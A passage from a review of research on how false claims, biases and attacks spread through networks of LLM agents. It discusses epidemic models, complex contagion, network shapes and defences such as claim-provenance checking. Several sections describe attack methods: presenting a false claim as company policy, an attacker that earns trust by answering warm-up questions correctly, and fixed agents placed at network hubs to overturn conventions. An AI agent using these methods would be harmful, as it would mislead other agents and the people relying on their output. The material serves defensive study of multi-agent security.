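4. the largest eigenvalue of the network

The claim tends to spread at first if R is above one. Suppose half of the agents already have a correction, exposed agents adopt the claim two thirds of the time, an infectious agent sends 0.12 exposures over each link, and each agent has 16 links. R is then 0.5 × 2/3 × 0.12 × 16 = 0.64. If the corrected agents lost their corrections, R would double to 1.28.

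### Enough links to vote, few enough to contain an error

Links are also useful because they let agents compare answers. Niu, Shu and Zhao calculate how many links an agent needs if it takes a majority vote among its own answer and one from each neighbour. They assume that every answer is independent and has the same chance of being right. In their example of 32 agents, each answer is right 65% of the time and the vote must be right at least 90% of the time, so each agent needs at least 16 links, for a vote among 17 answers.

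If every agent has at least 16 links, the largest eigenvalue is at least 16. It is lowest when every agent has exactly 16, since extra links or hubs can only raise it. With 0.12 exposures per link, this gives a minimum R for any network that votes accurately enough:

| Chance that an exposure leads to adoption | R with 16 links each | R with 31 links each | Networks that meet both requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
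| 1/6 | 0.32 | 0.62 | Any with at least 16 links per agent |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 1.24 | Those with at least 16 links per agent and a largest eigenvalue below 25 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | 2.48 | None |

In the last row, a network with few enough links to contain the error has too few for an accurate vote. To resolve this conflict, an operator would have to change the agents instead of the topology, for example by making them more accurate or quicker to correct a claim.

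The conflict is real within the model, but the figure of 16 assumes that agents' answers are independent. Language models often make the same mistakes, so a real team might need more links, or might not reach 90% with any number of links. The calculation also assumes that agents weigh 17 answers when they vote, but that a single neighbour can persuade them when the false claim spreads. One mistaken neighbour would find it much harder to convince an agent that always waited for a majority.

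### When extra links make no difference

So far each new link has added exposure, as it does when an agent sends every message to all its neighbours. But many agents can send only a limited number of messages. Suppose an infectious agent sends 1.8 exposures in total before it is corrected. That comes to 0.225 per link if it has 8 links and 0.06 if it has 30. If two thirds of exposures lead to adoption, the agent causes 1.8 × 2/3 = 1.2 new cases in both networks.

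Niu, Shu and Zhao prove that under this rule R is the same for every topology, even one with hubs, if all agents are equally susceptible and each has at least one outgoing link.

Whether extra links are dangerous therefore depends on how agents divide their messages. A shared channel that copies everything to everyone is close to the first rule, while an agent that can make ten calls per task is close to the second. But a tight limit on calls may also prevent agents from sending all the answers that a vote needs.

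### What happened in 21,000 simulated runs

Niu, Shu and Zhao simulated the spread of a claim among 32 agents. They did 500 runs for each combination of seven link counts, three adoption probabilities and the two sending rules. They counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents adopted the claim.

The table shows four of the combinations in which every link added exposure. The last column gives the theoretical chance that a spread that starts from one case in a very large network does not die out early. In this type of model, that chance is 1 − 1/R when R is above one.

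| Links per agent | Chance of adoption | R | Runs with an outbreak | 1 − 1/R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/3 | 0.64 | 4.6% | 0% |
| 30 | 1/3 | 1.20 | 19.6% | 17% |
| 16 | 2/3 | 1.28 | 26.6% | 22% |
| 30 | 2/3 | 2.40 | 58.4% | 58% |

At an R of 1.20, fewer than one run in five had an outbreak. A typical case caused more than one new case on average, but many caused none, and the spread ends if the first few cases cause none. At an R of 0.64, about one run in 22 still had an outbreak. In a network of this size, the chance of an outbreak doesn't change abruptly when R passes one.

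Networks with the same R can also differ in their risk of an outbreak. With a fixed sending budget and an R of 1.2, between 15.8% and 28.2% of runs became outbreaks, depending on the number of links. Topology had no effect on R but still affected how the spread developed after it started.

### Six copies of Grok

The same researchers used a real model to test the effect of links. They placed six copies of grok-4.3 in a ring with two links per agent, a network with four and a complete network with five. The agents worked on 36 fictional questions, each with two possible answers. In every trial, one agent began with the wrong answer and reported it to its neighbours.

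| Links per agent | Neighbours that adopted the error in the first round, on average | Share of exposed neighbours that adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 1.667 | 0.333 |

Extra links led to more errors only because more agents heard the wrong answer. An agent that heard it was no more likely to adopt it than in a network with fewer links.

The design made this result almost inevitable. Each agent had a private source that gave the right answer, with a stated reliability of 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 or 0.90. The neighbour's wrong report had a stated reliability of 0.80. An agent that trusted the higher number would adopt the error if its own source was at 0.74 or 0.78, as it was for two agents in six. Grok followed this rule in all 420 decisions, so the reproduction number was one third of the number of neighbours, which gives 0.667, 1.333 and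 1.667 for 2, 4 and 5 neighbours.

The test used one model, Grok, and only three networks. It can show that Grok follows a stated rule consistently and that, under this rule, more links mean more exposures and more first-round errors. Niu, Shu and Zhao describe it as a test of following instructions, and it does not measure how readily Grok accepts another agent's claims when the sources have no numerical labels.

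The test also shows why a first-round average above one does not guarantee further spread. On 12 of the questions, the researchers let the error spread until it stopped. In the complete network, it always stopped after the first round, because at most two agents could adopt it and both had already heard it. On average, 1.67 of the five other agents ended up adopting it, the same as in the network with four links. In the ring, the average was one agent.

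### An estimate of contagious bias

In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) tries to measure how evaluator bias passes among three agents. An agent has this bias if it favours a particular style of reasoning when judging other agents' answers. The agents were three copies of a DeepSeek model. Liu told one to favour step-by-step answers when judging and another to favour evidence, and gave the third no preference. The agents answered questions in one of five styles. Each time an evaluator compared two answers, the software increased the winning style's weight by 8% and reduced the losing style's by 4%, so the agent would use the winning style more often.

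After 20 rounds, Liu measured how far each agent's weights had moved. The results for the six pairings of evaluator and agent ranged from 0.143 to 0.304. Liu put them in a matrix, found that its largest eigenvalue was 1.391, and interpreted this as a sign that bias would amplify if all three agents judged one another.

That conclusion does not follow, because Liu also entered a 1 for each agent's influence on itself. With those entries, almost any influence between the agents pushes the eigenvalue above one. Without them it is 0.391, as the paper acknowledges. A reproduction number counts only new cases, but a matrix that takes a whole system from one round to the next also has to include agents that stay as they were. A 1 in that matrix means that an agent keeps its condition completely. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), which models unsupported claims, uses a round-to-round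 matrix to judge whether the claims fade and defines its reproduction number separately.

The six measurements also record only how far the weights moved, not in which direction, so an agent that moved away from the evaluator's favourite style would count as influenced by it. When Liu replaced the evaluators with coin flips, the weights still moved by 0.134 on average, compared with 0.202 for the real evaluators. In a second comparison, with evaluators from three companies, coin flips moved the weights slightly further than the real evaluators did. Neither difference was statistically significant. When all three DeepSeek agents did judge one another, the diversity of their styles fell by only 0.9% to 1.6%. Bias may well pass between agents this way, but this experiment is weak evidence of this and provides no usable estimate of R.

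### Dying out above one, doing harm below it

The largest eigenvalue can overestimate or underestimate spread depending on the topology, as the ring and the star show. In a ring with a transmission probability of 0.6, multiplying that probability by the largest eigenvalue gives 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which suggests growth. But a newly affected agent has only one neighbour left to affect, because the other passed it the attack. It therefore causes 0.6 new cases on average, so the spread soon dies out. The average outbreak affects about four agents whether the ring has 17 agents or 17,000. The eigenvalue is too high here because it includes copies sent back to agents that already have them.

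The star has the opposite problem. Draief and colleagues show that an outbreak that starts at the hub can be sizeable even when the product of the transmission probability and the largest eigenvalue is below one. Suppose a hub has links to 10,000 other agents and the transmission probability is 0.008. The largest eigenvalue is 100, so the product is 0.8. An outbreak affects 81 agents on average if it starts at the hub and fewer than two if it starts anywhere else, so the product alone is not enough to predict its size.

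Averages also hide differences between agents. In the 30-agent simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53% of infected agents infected nobody, and the most active 20% caused 69% of the infections. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run. Some agents that infected nobody may have caught the text late, when few others were left to infect. Still, an operator who can repair only a few agents at a time would probably do better starting with the most widely read ones than choosing at random.

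Keeping R below one also does little to limit the total harm if new attacks keep arriving. If R is 0.5 and outside messages compromise 1,000 agents a day, spread between agents raises the total to about 2,000 a day. Cutting links between agents could at best halve that number, because the outside messages would still compromise 1,000.

R has no timescale. An R of 2 means cases double every round, but a round could last a week or a minute. Repair reduces R only if it happens before the affected agent finishes spreading the attack. A nightly reset would have come too late to stop the message on Microsoft's test platform, which passed through six agents and returned to the first within minutes.

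## Errors and conventions that spread by agreement

Reproduction numbers suit simple contagion, where one affected agent alone can cause new cases. False claims and shared habits are naturally modelled as complex contagion, where an agent usually adopts something only after several neighbours have. If adoption takes two affected neighbours, a single affected agent causes no new cases, but two adjacent ones may start a spread that reaches the whole network.

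### Two neighbours instead of one

Suppose 12 agents stand in a ring, each linked to the two nearest agents on either side. Agents 1 and 2 start with a false claim, and every other agent adopts it once two of its neighbours hold it. Agents 3 and 12 are linked to both seeds, so they adopt the claim in the first round. In the second round, agent 4 adopts it from agents 2 and 3, and agent 11 adopts it from agents 1 and 12. Two more agents adopt the claim each round, so all 12 hold it after five rounds.

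If agent 2 swaps its link to agent 3 for one to agent 7, across the ring, and agent 1 swaps its link to agent 12 for one to agent 8, the network still has 24 links. But no agent is now linked to both seeds, so no other agent adopts the claim.

| | All links local | Two links moved across the ring |
|---|---|---|
| One neighbour is enough | All 12 agents after three rounds | All 12 agents after two rounds |
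| Two neighbours must agree | All 12 agents after five rounds | Only the two seeds |

Replacing local links with long-range ones speeds up simple contagion, which needs only one exposure, but can stop complex contagion, which needs several. An agent at the end of a long-range link hears a claim from only one source, while agents in a cluster tend to hear it from several neighbours at once.

Complex contagion also depends on the size and position of the starting group. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026) simulated firms taking up digital tools. Under a strict rule that a firm adopts only if at least two of its neighbours have, adoption never spread from a single firm. It spread when the starting group was large enough and its members were close together or bridged different parts of the network.

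*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* cites research by Wan, Riedl and Lazer showing that clustered networks have the advantage only when agents rarely adopt without reinforcement and are very likely to adopt with it. If one neighbour is often enough to persuade an agent, long-range links become useful again.

### How agents respond to a head count

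Whether a claim spreads by simple or complex contagion depends on how an agent's chance of adopting it rises with the number of neighbours who hold it. The *Coherence-Driven* study measured this in a language model by telling agents how many of their ten peers had accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston. A plausible forecast needed about three endorsements from experts to reach a 50% chance of adoption, but more than nine from unreliable sources.

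The study then let 30 agents influence each other, using a forecast that only sometimes caught on. With the small model Qwen2.5-3B, the forecast reached an average of 67% of agents on clustered networks and 43% on nearly random ones with the same number of links. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 83% and 65%.

The instructions partly produced this result, because they described the agent as someone who tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, which is close to a definition of complex contagion. The same model showed simple contagion when the instructions made agents credulous, since one peer was then enough to persuade them. When the instructions made agents highly sceptical, there was no contagion, however many peers accepted the claim.

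An established claim was also hard to remove. The study added agents that never gave up the forecast, kept them in place until everyone believed it, and then withdrew them. The remaining agents went on believing it because each saw that its neighbours still agreed.

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested whether agents respond to the number of neighbours who have shared a post or to the proportion. They told a Mistral model how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, and asked whether it would share it too. When two of ten accounts had shared the post, the model did so at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the rate was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. The proportion was the same in both cases, so a fixed proportion cannot explain the difference, and Baumann and Starnini found that a fixed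 number does not fit either.

A post's content mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of three accounts had shared a post supporting gun ownership, the model shared it 82% of the time. For the other three posts, the rate was at most 23%. The gun ownership post could therefore spread from a single contact to agents that needed more of their contacts to agree before they shared a different post.

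Baumann and Starnini used these measurements to predict what would happen in networks of 1,000 agents. The predictions were accurate when they accounted for how many contacts each agent had. They generally failed when they assigned every agent the response measured in one large group, so a test in a chat room where everyone sees everyone can be a poor guide to a network with hubs.

### From an outdated notice to a false consensus

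In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed single false claims through teams of agents. They counted an agent as affected if its output stated the claim or depended on it. They considered a team to have reached a false consensus if the share of affected agents stayed above a set level for several rounds.

In a test of six widely used frameworks for building agent teams, the first agent in each team received a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In LangChain and MetaGPT, where agents work in a chain, the error advanced one agent at a time. In CrewAI and LangGraph, a central agent passed it to all the workers. In AutoGen and CAMEL, where agents broadcast to each other, it reached nearly every agent within three message steps. The error eventually affected every agent in five of the six frameworks, even in some teams with a reviewer.

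The error becomes harder to catch because agents build on each other's work. If the plan names the wrong source, the coding agent assumes it is right, and the reviewer then uses it as a standard. A reviewer that compares the code with the plan will find that they match, so the comparison won't reveal the error.

False consensus can form without complex contagion, in which a second affected neighbour adds more influence than the first. In Xie and colleagues' model, each affected neighbour has a separate chance of passing on the error, and one success is enough. They estimated that chance at 37% per round for the broadcasting teams. The error is then passed on 60% of the time with two affected neighbours (1 − 0.63²) and 75% of the time with three, so each extra neighbour adds less than the one before. The model closely matched the observed spread, so repeated exposure could account for these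 cases of false consensus. But the researchers did not vary the number of agreeing neighbours separately, so their results do not rule out an extra effect of agreement.

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In LangGraph, an error that began with the central agent affected the whole team, while one that began with a worker affected 9.7% of it. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%.

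Xie and colleagues also report that late corrections leave more work to redo. A correction at step 2 came after one round of contaminated work, and a correction at step 6 came after 3.9 rounds. These figures don't show that agents become less willing to accept a correction.

A false claim seldom reached the finished work when an attacker inserted it plainly into the messages. When the attacker presented it as company policy, it got through in 85% to 100% of runs in five frameworks, but in only 32% to 52% in CrewAI. It got through every time in LangGraph, which has the same central layout as CrewAI, so layout alone does not determine the risk.

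### Tracing each claim to its source

As a defence, Xie and colleagues built software that sits between the agents and keeps a graph of where each claim came from. It splits every message into single claims and compares each with those it has already confirmed. It lets supported claims through and sends contradicted ones back to the sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite. Claims that are neither supported nor contradicted go through one of three procedures.

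| Mode | Treatment of uncertain claims | Runs with no error in the finished work | Tokens per usable, error-free result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Forward them with a warning label | 89% | 21,227 |
| Balanced | Verify those from influential agents | 93% | 30,844 |
| Strict | Verify all of them | 94% | 57,610 |

These figures are averages over three frameworks and three kinds of attack. The fast mode's worst result was 58%, for LangGraph when the attacker invoked company policy. Asking agents to review their own messages averaged only 32%.

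Blocking bad claims was essential. In a separate test, only 2% of runs were free of the error without any protection, and 3% were when the software detected bad claims but did not block them. The software also needs a reference to check claims against. Here it used a knowledge base that the researchers had built, so the results may not carry over to questions that have no reliable reference.

### One agent that never changes its mind

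An agent can also move part of the way towards its neighbours' view. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to study how people's opinions change in groups. Each agent assigns a probability to every possible answer and updates it each round:

new view = γ × original view + (1 − γ) × [α × current view + (1 − α) × average of neighbours' views]

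The number γ measures an agent's attachment to its original view, and α measures its reluctance to move from its current one. The average gives more weight to neighbours the agent trusts more.

Suppose two honest agents and an attacker all talk to each other. The honest agents initially give a false answer a probability of 0%, while the attacker always gives it 100%. Let γ = 0 and α = 0.5, with each honest agent trusting its two neighbours equally. After one round, the honest agents' belief in the false answer is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 0) = 25%. It rises to 44% after two rounds, 58% after three and 94% after ten.

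The honest agents outnumber the attacker and agree with each other, but they still converge on the attacker's position, because they move towards it every round and the attacker never moves. The same happens in any connected network if one agent never updates and all the others have γ = 0 and keep giving their neighbours some weight.

Some attachment to their original view prevents the honest agents from being completely won over. With γ = 0.2, their belief in the false answer settles at 50%, or at 17% if they also cut the attacker's share of their trust from a half to a tenth. With γ = 0, the same cut only slows the rise in belief, which reaches 40% after ten rounds and keeps growing.

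Abedini and colleagues compared the model with discussions among agents running on six language models. The agents answered multiple-choice questions about common sense and about which software tool suits a task. They reported their probabilities over ten rounds, while the attacker defended a wrong answer the researchers had given it. With γ, α and the trust weights fitted to the discussions, the model explained 85% to 98% of the variation in the reported probabilities. Fitted only to the early rounds, it explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three. Results were weakest for the smallest language model, Ministral-3-14B.

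In teams of six, the attacker turned honest agents from a right answer to a wrong one 65% of the time when it was at the centre of a star network. The rate was 33% in a complete network and 24% when the attacker was at the edge of a star. These figures cover only questions that the honest agents all got right when no attacker was present.

### Trust that an attacker can earn

Under the model, giving unreliable agents less weight should help. To test this, Abedini and colleagues first had agents answer ten warm-up questions with known answers. Each agent's trust score was the square of its accuracy, so 80% accuracy gave a score of 0.64. The researchers attached these scores to messages and instructed the recipients to follow trusted agents instead of a simple majority.

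| Attack success rate | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 22% | 19% | 9% |
| Warm-up scores, ordinary attacker | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Warm-up scores, attacker that answers the warm-up correctly | 61% | 83% | 95% |
| Same attacker, with scores also updated on a random 20% of later questions | 8% | 35% | 15% |

The scores helped unless the attacker behaved well during the warm-up. In that case, the attack was far more successful than with no scores, because the honest agents had been told to follow the agent with the best record. Later updates repaired much of the damage, but GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS-120B still did worse than with no scores.

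The attacker in this test knew which questions were the warm-up, which is a worst case for the defence. But the defence had the advantage of checking answers against known solutions. A company without such solutions for its own work would have to test agents on other questions, and an agent could earn trust on those and then misuse that trust.

### Overturning a convention

Agents may need to agree on a convention even when no option is more correct than another, such as a date format for shared files. Critical mass is the smallest share of agents that can overturn a convention by consistently sticking to a different one. It was about 25% in experiments with groups of people, and between 10% and 40% in theoretical models.

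Passaro and colleagues measured it for language models with a naming game. Two agents meet, each says one of two words, and both score points if the words match. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings. An earlier study had recorded how likely four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) were to say each word for every possible memory. Passaro and colleagues used these probabilities instead of running the models, which let them simulate 1,000 to 100,000 agents. They used 11 pairs of words, such as "tall" and "short".

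The researchers first let conventions form. For three of the four models, agreement came fastest when every agent could meet every other (fully mixed) and slowest, by a factor of up to 12, when each agent had only four neighbours. Topology sometimes changed the outcome too. GPT-4o agents usually settled on "tall" when fully mixed and on "short" when they had four neighbours each. Llama agents never agreed on "young" or "old" when fully mixed, but always did with four fixed neighbours. That agreement depended on meeting the same partners repeatedly, since it disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the neighbours before every meeting.

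To find the critical mass, Passaro and colleagues started 10,000 agents on one word and fixed some of them permanently on the other. They looked for the smallest fixed share that converted the population in at least half of 200 runs. The medians on two uneven networks were:

| Position of the fixed agents | Most uneven network | More even network |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the most links | 3% | 6% |
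| Random agents | 16% | 13% |
| Agents with the fewest links | 35% | 15% |

An attacker who controls the hubs of the most uneven network therefore needs about 260 agents, compared with 1,600 chosen at random or 3,490 chosen from the least connected. These agents only have to keep saying the same word, without sending hidden instructions or breaking into anything.

The three shares differ widely but represent a similar amount of influence. Each meeting in the simulation starts from a randomly chosen link, so an agent takes part in proportion to its number of links. The distribution of links implies that, on the most uneven network, the best-connected 2.6% of agents have about 16% of all link ends, a random 16% have about 16%, and the least-connected 35% have about 17%. On the more even network, the figure is about 13% in all three cases. In these median cases, the population therefore changed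 when the fixed agents accounted for about a sixth of participation in meetings on the first network and an eighth on the second. This is only a rough guide, because the average critical mass at the hubs of the most uneven network was 9%, well above the median.

### Fully mixed tests can be too reassuring

Passaro and colleagues also compared networks in which fixed agents held random positions. The table gives the median critical mass separately for the word a fully mixed population prefers and for the other word.

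| Model | Convention to overturn | Four links each | Most uneven network | Fully mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Preferred word | 12% | 15% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Other word | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| Phi-4 | Preferred word | 13% | 21% | 29% |
| Phi-4 | Other word | 10% | 19% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | Preferred word | 42% | 37% | 44% |
| QwQ-32B | Other word | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Preferred word | 31% | 26% | 24% |
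| Llama 3.1 70B | Other word | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

For most models, networked populations were easier to convert than fully mixed ones. A company that tested Phi-4 agents in one large, fully mixed group might conclude that an attacker needed to control more than a quarter of them, when half that share would be enough in a sparse network. But Llama's preferred words were easiest to overturn in the fully mixed population.

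The number of fixed agents needed also varied widely around the medians, depending on the pair of words. For six pairs, between one and 32 fixed agents out of 10,000 could overturn the convention that Llama agents did not prefer. In 15 cases, all with Llama, the starting convention collapsed without any fixed agents. In 27 others, overturning it required at least 95% of the population to be fixed agents.

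In each of these populations, every agent ran on the same model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed models from seven families in naming games and found that the stronger model's word became the convention. The choice of models could therefore change a convention even if no agent is committed to a particular word.

### Well-meaning agents with false information

Conversation can make a team less accurate even when every agent is honest. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage to some members of three-agent teams that debated questions of common sense, fact and morality. They compared the teams with a majority vote among three copies of the same model that answered separately, with the same number of copies reading the passage.

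With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than separate answers. On moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse when the debating agents voted, because the misinformed agent persuaded others that would otherwise have outvoted it. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was often better, by up to 24 points. These debates used only passages that two other models had confirmed as misleading, so an ordinary false statement would probably do less harm.

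Misinformed agents had more influence because they disagreed with the others more often, not because they were more persuasive. An informed agent switched its answer no more often when it disagreed with a misinformed agent than when it disagreed with another informed one. Speaking order also mattered, as others adopted a misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, compared with 0% to 17% when it spoke first.

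When all three agents had read the false passage and then voted, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy. The warning did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never improved accuracy, perhaps because the others had already stated their answers.

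### Persuasion in dense and sparse networks

Dense links can protect agents against one persuader but not against two. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) placed agents on five networks of 18 to 42 nodes, copied from real Twitter connections. In 4,400 runs with four models, one or two agents tried over ten rounds to change the others' views on policy statements.

With a single persuader, 22% to 52% of agents on the densest network moved clearly towards its view, compared with 69% to 83% on the sparser networks. When a second persuader argued the opposite, more agents moved towards the first persuader on the densest network (49% to 68%) than on the sparser ones (37% to 55%). Average views also ended closer to what the model would have said without any discussion when there were two persuaders.

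Density may not be the cause. Only one of the five networks was dense, and its agents also started with different views from those in the other networks, because the study set each agent's starting view by its position relative to the persuaders. The study found that agents not told to persuade still passed on some of the persuaders' influence, so counting only the persuaders' messages would miss part of the spread.

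### Whether copies count as separate support

A rule that requires several neighbours to agree protects an agent only if one neighbour can be wrong without the others being wrong too. Suppose both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely, and each source is right 80% of the time. If two independent sources agree, the chance that they are right is 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. If the second source always repeats the first, the chance stays at 80%. An agent that only counts how many sources agree would treat both cases the same.

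Because of common-cause failure, copies of one model usually fall between these extremes. Becker and colleagues found that when none of the copies had read a false passage, a vote among three differed in accuracy from a single answer by at most four percentage points. But when only one copy had read a false passage, the other two could outvote it. Agreement among copies is therefore useful evidence against a fault that reached only one of them, but much weaker evidence against a mistake the model tends to make or a false document that all of them have read.

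Agents in the *Coherence-Driven* experiments could not tell whether peers that accepted a forecast had each checked it or were all repeating one source. The prompt gave the number of peers that had accepted the forecast but not how they had reached their view.

### What a two-word game leaves out

In a naming game, agents earn points for agreeing and have no correct answer to check against. The game is a fair model of choosing a date format, but not of finding a fault in a program, where a test can show that the majority is wrong. An agent with good evidence may resist a large group, so the critical mass needed to spread a false claim could be much higher than for a word. It could also be lower, because agents can give reasons for a claim, which the naming game doesn't allow.

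In real tasks, agents also have more than two answers to choose from and see more than their last five meetings. Baumann and Starnini point out that applying responses from fully mixed groups to networks assumes that an agent's position in the network does not affect how it responds. This assumption is reasonable in the naming game, where agents never learn how many neighbours they have, but it may fail on a social network, where they can see how many of their contacts agree.

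Critical masses range from a single agent to nearly everyone within one simple game, so there is little reason to expect 3%, 16% or 35% to hold for another task. The advantage of hubs is more likely to carry over, because it appeared for every model in the naming games, in Abedini and colleagues' questions with right answers, and in the working teams that Xie and colleagues tested.

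## Which network designs limit spread

Operators can rarely change how likely a model is to accept what it reads, but they choose which agents can send messages to which others. That choice also affects how fast the agents work, how often they are right, and what happens when one fails.

### Six shapes compared

Besides the ring, the star and the complete network, an operator can choose a chain, a tree, or separate groups of agents joined by a few links. A chain is a ring with one link missing, and a tree has a root agent with branches below it.

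Suppose six agents have two-way links and a compromise starts at one of them, chosen at random. Under the first rule, every link carries the compromise with probability 0.4. Under the second, each agent's chances of passing the compromise on add up to 0.8 however many links it has, so an agent with two links has a 0.4 chance on each, and an agent with five has a 0.16 chance on each. In the "two groups" design, each group has three agents, all linked to one another, and a single link joins the groups.

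| Shape | Links | Most steps between two agents | Agents affected, fixed risk per link | Agents affected, fixed budget per sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Ring | 6 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Star | 5 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Tree | 5 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Two groups | 7 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Complete | 15 | 1 | 5.0 | 2.4 |

These averages include the first agent. The complete network is by far the worst when the risk per link is fixed, but the shapes hardly differ under a fixed budget.

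The starting point matters most in the star. With a fixed risk per link, a compromise affects 3.0 agents if it starts at the hub and 2.0 if it starts at the edge. With a fixed budget, it affects fewer agents from the hub (1.8) than from the edge (2.3), because the hub divides its budget among five neighbours while an edge agent uses its whole budget on the hub.

Each shape also has a natural place to stop a compromise, and a cost:

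| Shape | Where a compromise can stop | What the shape costs |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | At any agent that rejects it | Work is slow, and losing one agent cuts the chain |
| Ring | Only at two places, since it can travel both ways round | Work is slow in large rings, though the ring survives the loss of one agent |
| Star | At the hub | Losing the hub disconnects everyone, and a compromised hub can reach everyone directly |
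| Tree | At the agent above the affected branch | Losing that agent cuts off the branch, and the root depends on summaries |
| Separate groups | At the links between groups | Each group hears the other's evidence late, through one or two agents |
| Complete | Only at agents that resist it | Thirty messages per round for six agents, compared with ten in a star |

### NetSafe

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first experiments on how the shape of an agent network affects its safety. Six agents running on GPT-4o-mini answered the same question, read their neighbours' answers and reasons, and answered again, for ten rounds in all. In the main test, one of the six was an attacker that argued for a wrong answer. The team measured the accuracy of the other five in a chain, a ring, a tree, a star and a complete network.

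In the star, accuracy on true-or-false statements fell from 95.0% to 66.8%. That is a drop of 28 percentage points, or 29.7% of the starting value. Yu and colleagues concluded that highly connected networks are more exposed to misinformation. The published version, *NetSafe* (2025), includes the final accuracy with no attacker and with two:

| Shape | No attacker | One attacker | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
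| Chain | 93.7% | 84.2% | 81.4% |
| Ring | 91.8% | 78.2% | 71.7% |
| Tree | 92.6% | 75.0% | 63.4% |
| Star | 92.9% | 66.8% | 57.0% |
| Complete | 93.5% | 80.4% | 58.5% |

The figures only partly support the conclusion. The complete network has the most links, yet with one attacker it did better than the ring, the tree and the star. It did worse than the ring and the tree only with two attackers.

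The star also seems to have more links than a plain star would. Yu and colleagues score each network's efficiency as the average of 1 ÷ distance over all pairs of agents. A plain star of six agents would score 0.67. The reported score of 0.83 matches a hub whose five neighbours also form a ring, which has ten links instead of five. The extra links would help explain why the attacker's position made little difference. On commonsense questions, final accuracy was 53.5% with the attacker at the centre and 55.5% with it at the edge, where it would still have had three neighbours.

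The attacker's share of each agent's input may explain the results better than the number of links. In the complete network, each honest agent has five neighbours, and a single attacker is one of them. In the hub-and-ring network, the attacker is one of three neighbours and still reaches everyone. A second attacker in the complete network doubled the share to two in five, and accuracy fell by another 22 points.

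Network shape mattered less when agents could check an answer for themselves. On mathematical problems with one attacker, all five networks scored between 83% and 86%, and the complete network scored highest. Attackers that argued for stereotypes had almost no effect in any network, because the honest agents nearly always recognised them.

The choice of model mattered more than the shape of the network. When Yu and colleagues repeated the factual test with Claude 3 Haiku, accuracy fell to 29% in the chain and 9% in the star. The chain was still the most accurate shape and the star the least, but even the chain was much less accurate than any network of GPT-4o-mini agents. These models are from 2024, so the ranking of shapes is more useful now than the percentages.

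### Why a chain can be the safest shape or the weakest

In other experiments, chains often perform worst. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems, which ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. The tasks were coding, mathematics, translation and judging texts. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat systems (where agents talk back and forth as equals) and 23.7% in linear systems, or chains.

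In NetSafe, every agent answered the whole question and the score was an average over the honest agents, whereas Huang and colleagues scored only the finished work. The attacker in NetSafe's chain sat at one end, so most agents were several steps away. In Huang and colleagues' linear systems, the faulty agent wrote the code, and the agents after it had to build on that code. A chain therefore protects agents far from the fault, but it gives the last agent no second version to compare with the one it receives.

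Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's resilience to a higher-level agent that sees several attempts at the same task. A hierarchy that gave each subordinate a different task would lack that protection. The comparison may overstate the advantage of hierarchies, because two of the six systems did only coding, the task that errors damaged most, and neither was hierarchical.

*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) compared network shapes more directly by using the same five agents in each. The agents predicted people's income, risk of reoffending or return to hospital. The researchers replaced an answer from one or more agents with a sexist answer and justification, then let those agents carry on normally. They counted how many later decisions differed from those in a run without the replacement.

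With Qwen3-8B, a biased answer early in the chain changed 25% to 32% of the next agent's decisions. In the star, a biased answer from the centre changed about 27% of the other agents' decisions. Biased answers from one, two or three edge agents had almost no effect on the centre's final decisions, and biased answers from four changed only about 13.5% of them. In complete networks and networks where each agent had three neighbours, decisions changed little until four of the five agents had given the biased answer.

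Dense networks did well here partly because the bias entered only once. Each agent could compare the biased answer with several ordinary ones, and the injected agents soon returned to normal. In NetSafe, by contrast, the attacker kept arguing for ten rounds. A final majority vote also kept some individual changes from affecting the group's decision. In one test, 10% of individual decisions changed but only 5% of group decisions did.

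An agent can change its decision without adopting the bias. In chains and rings, the injected answer disrupted Gemma-4-26B-A4B's work by shifting many of its decisions in the direction opposite to the bias.

The best network shape also depends on the task. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to GPT-4o agents in a star, a chain and a mesh, where agents communicate without a central coordinator. The table shows how often the agents completed these requests.

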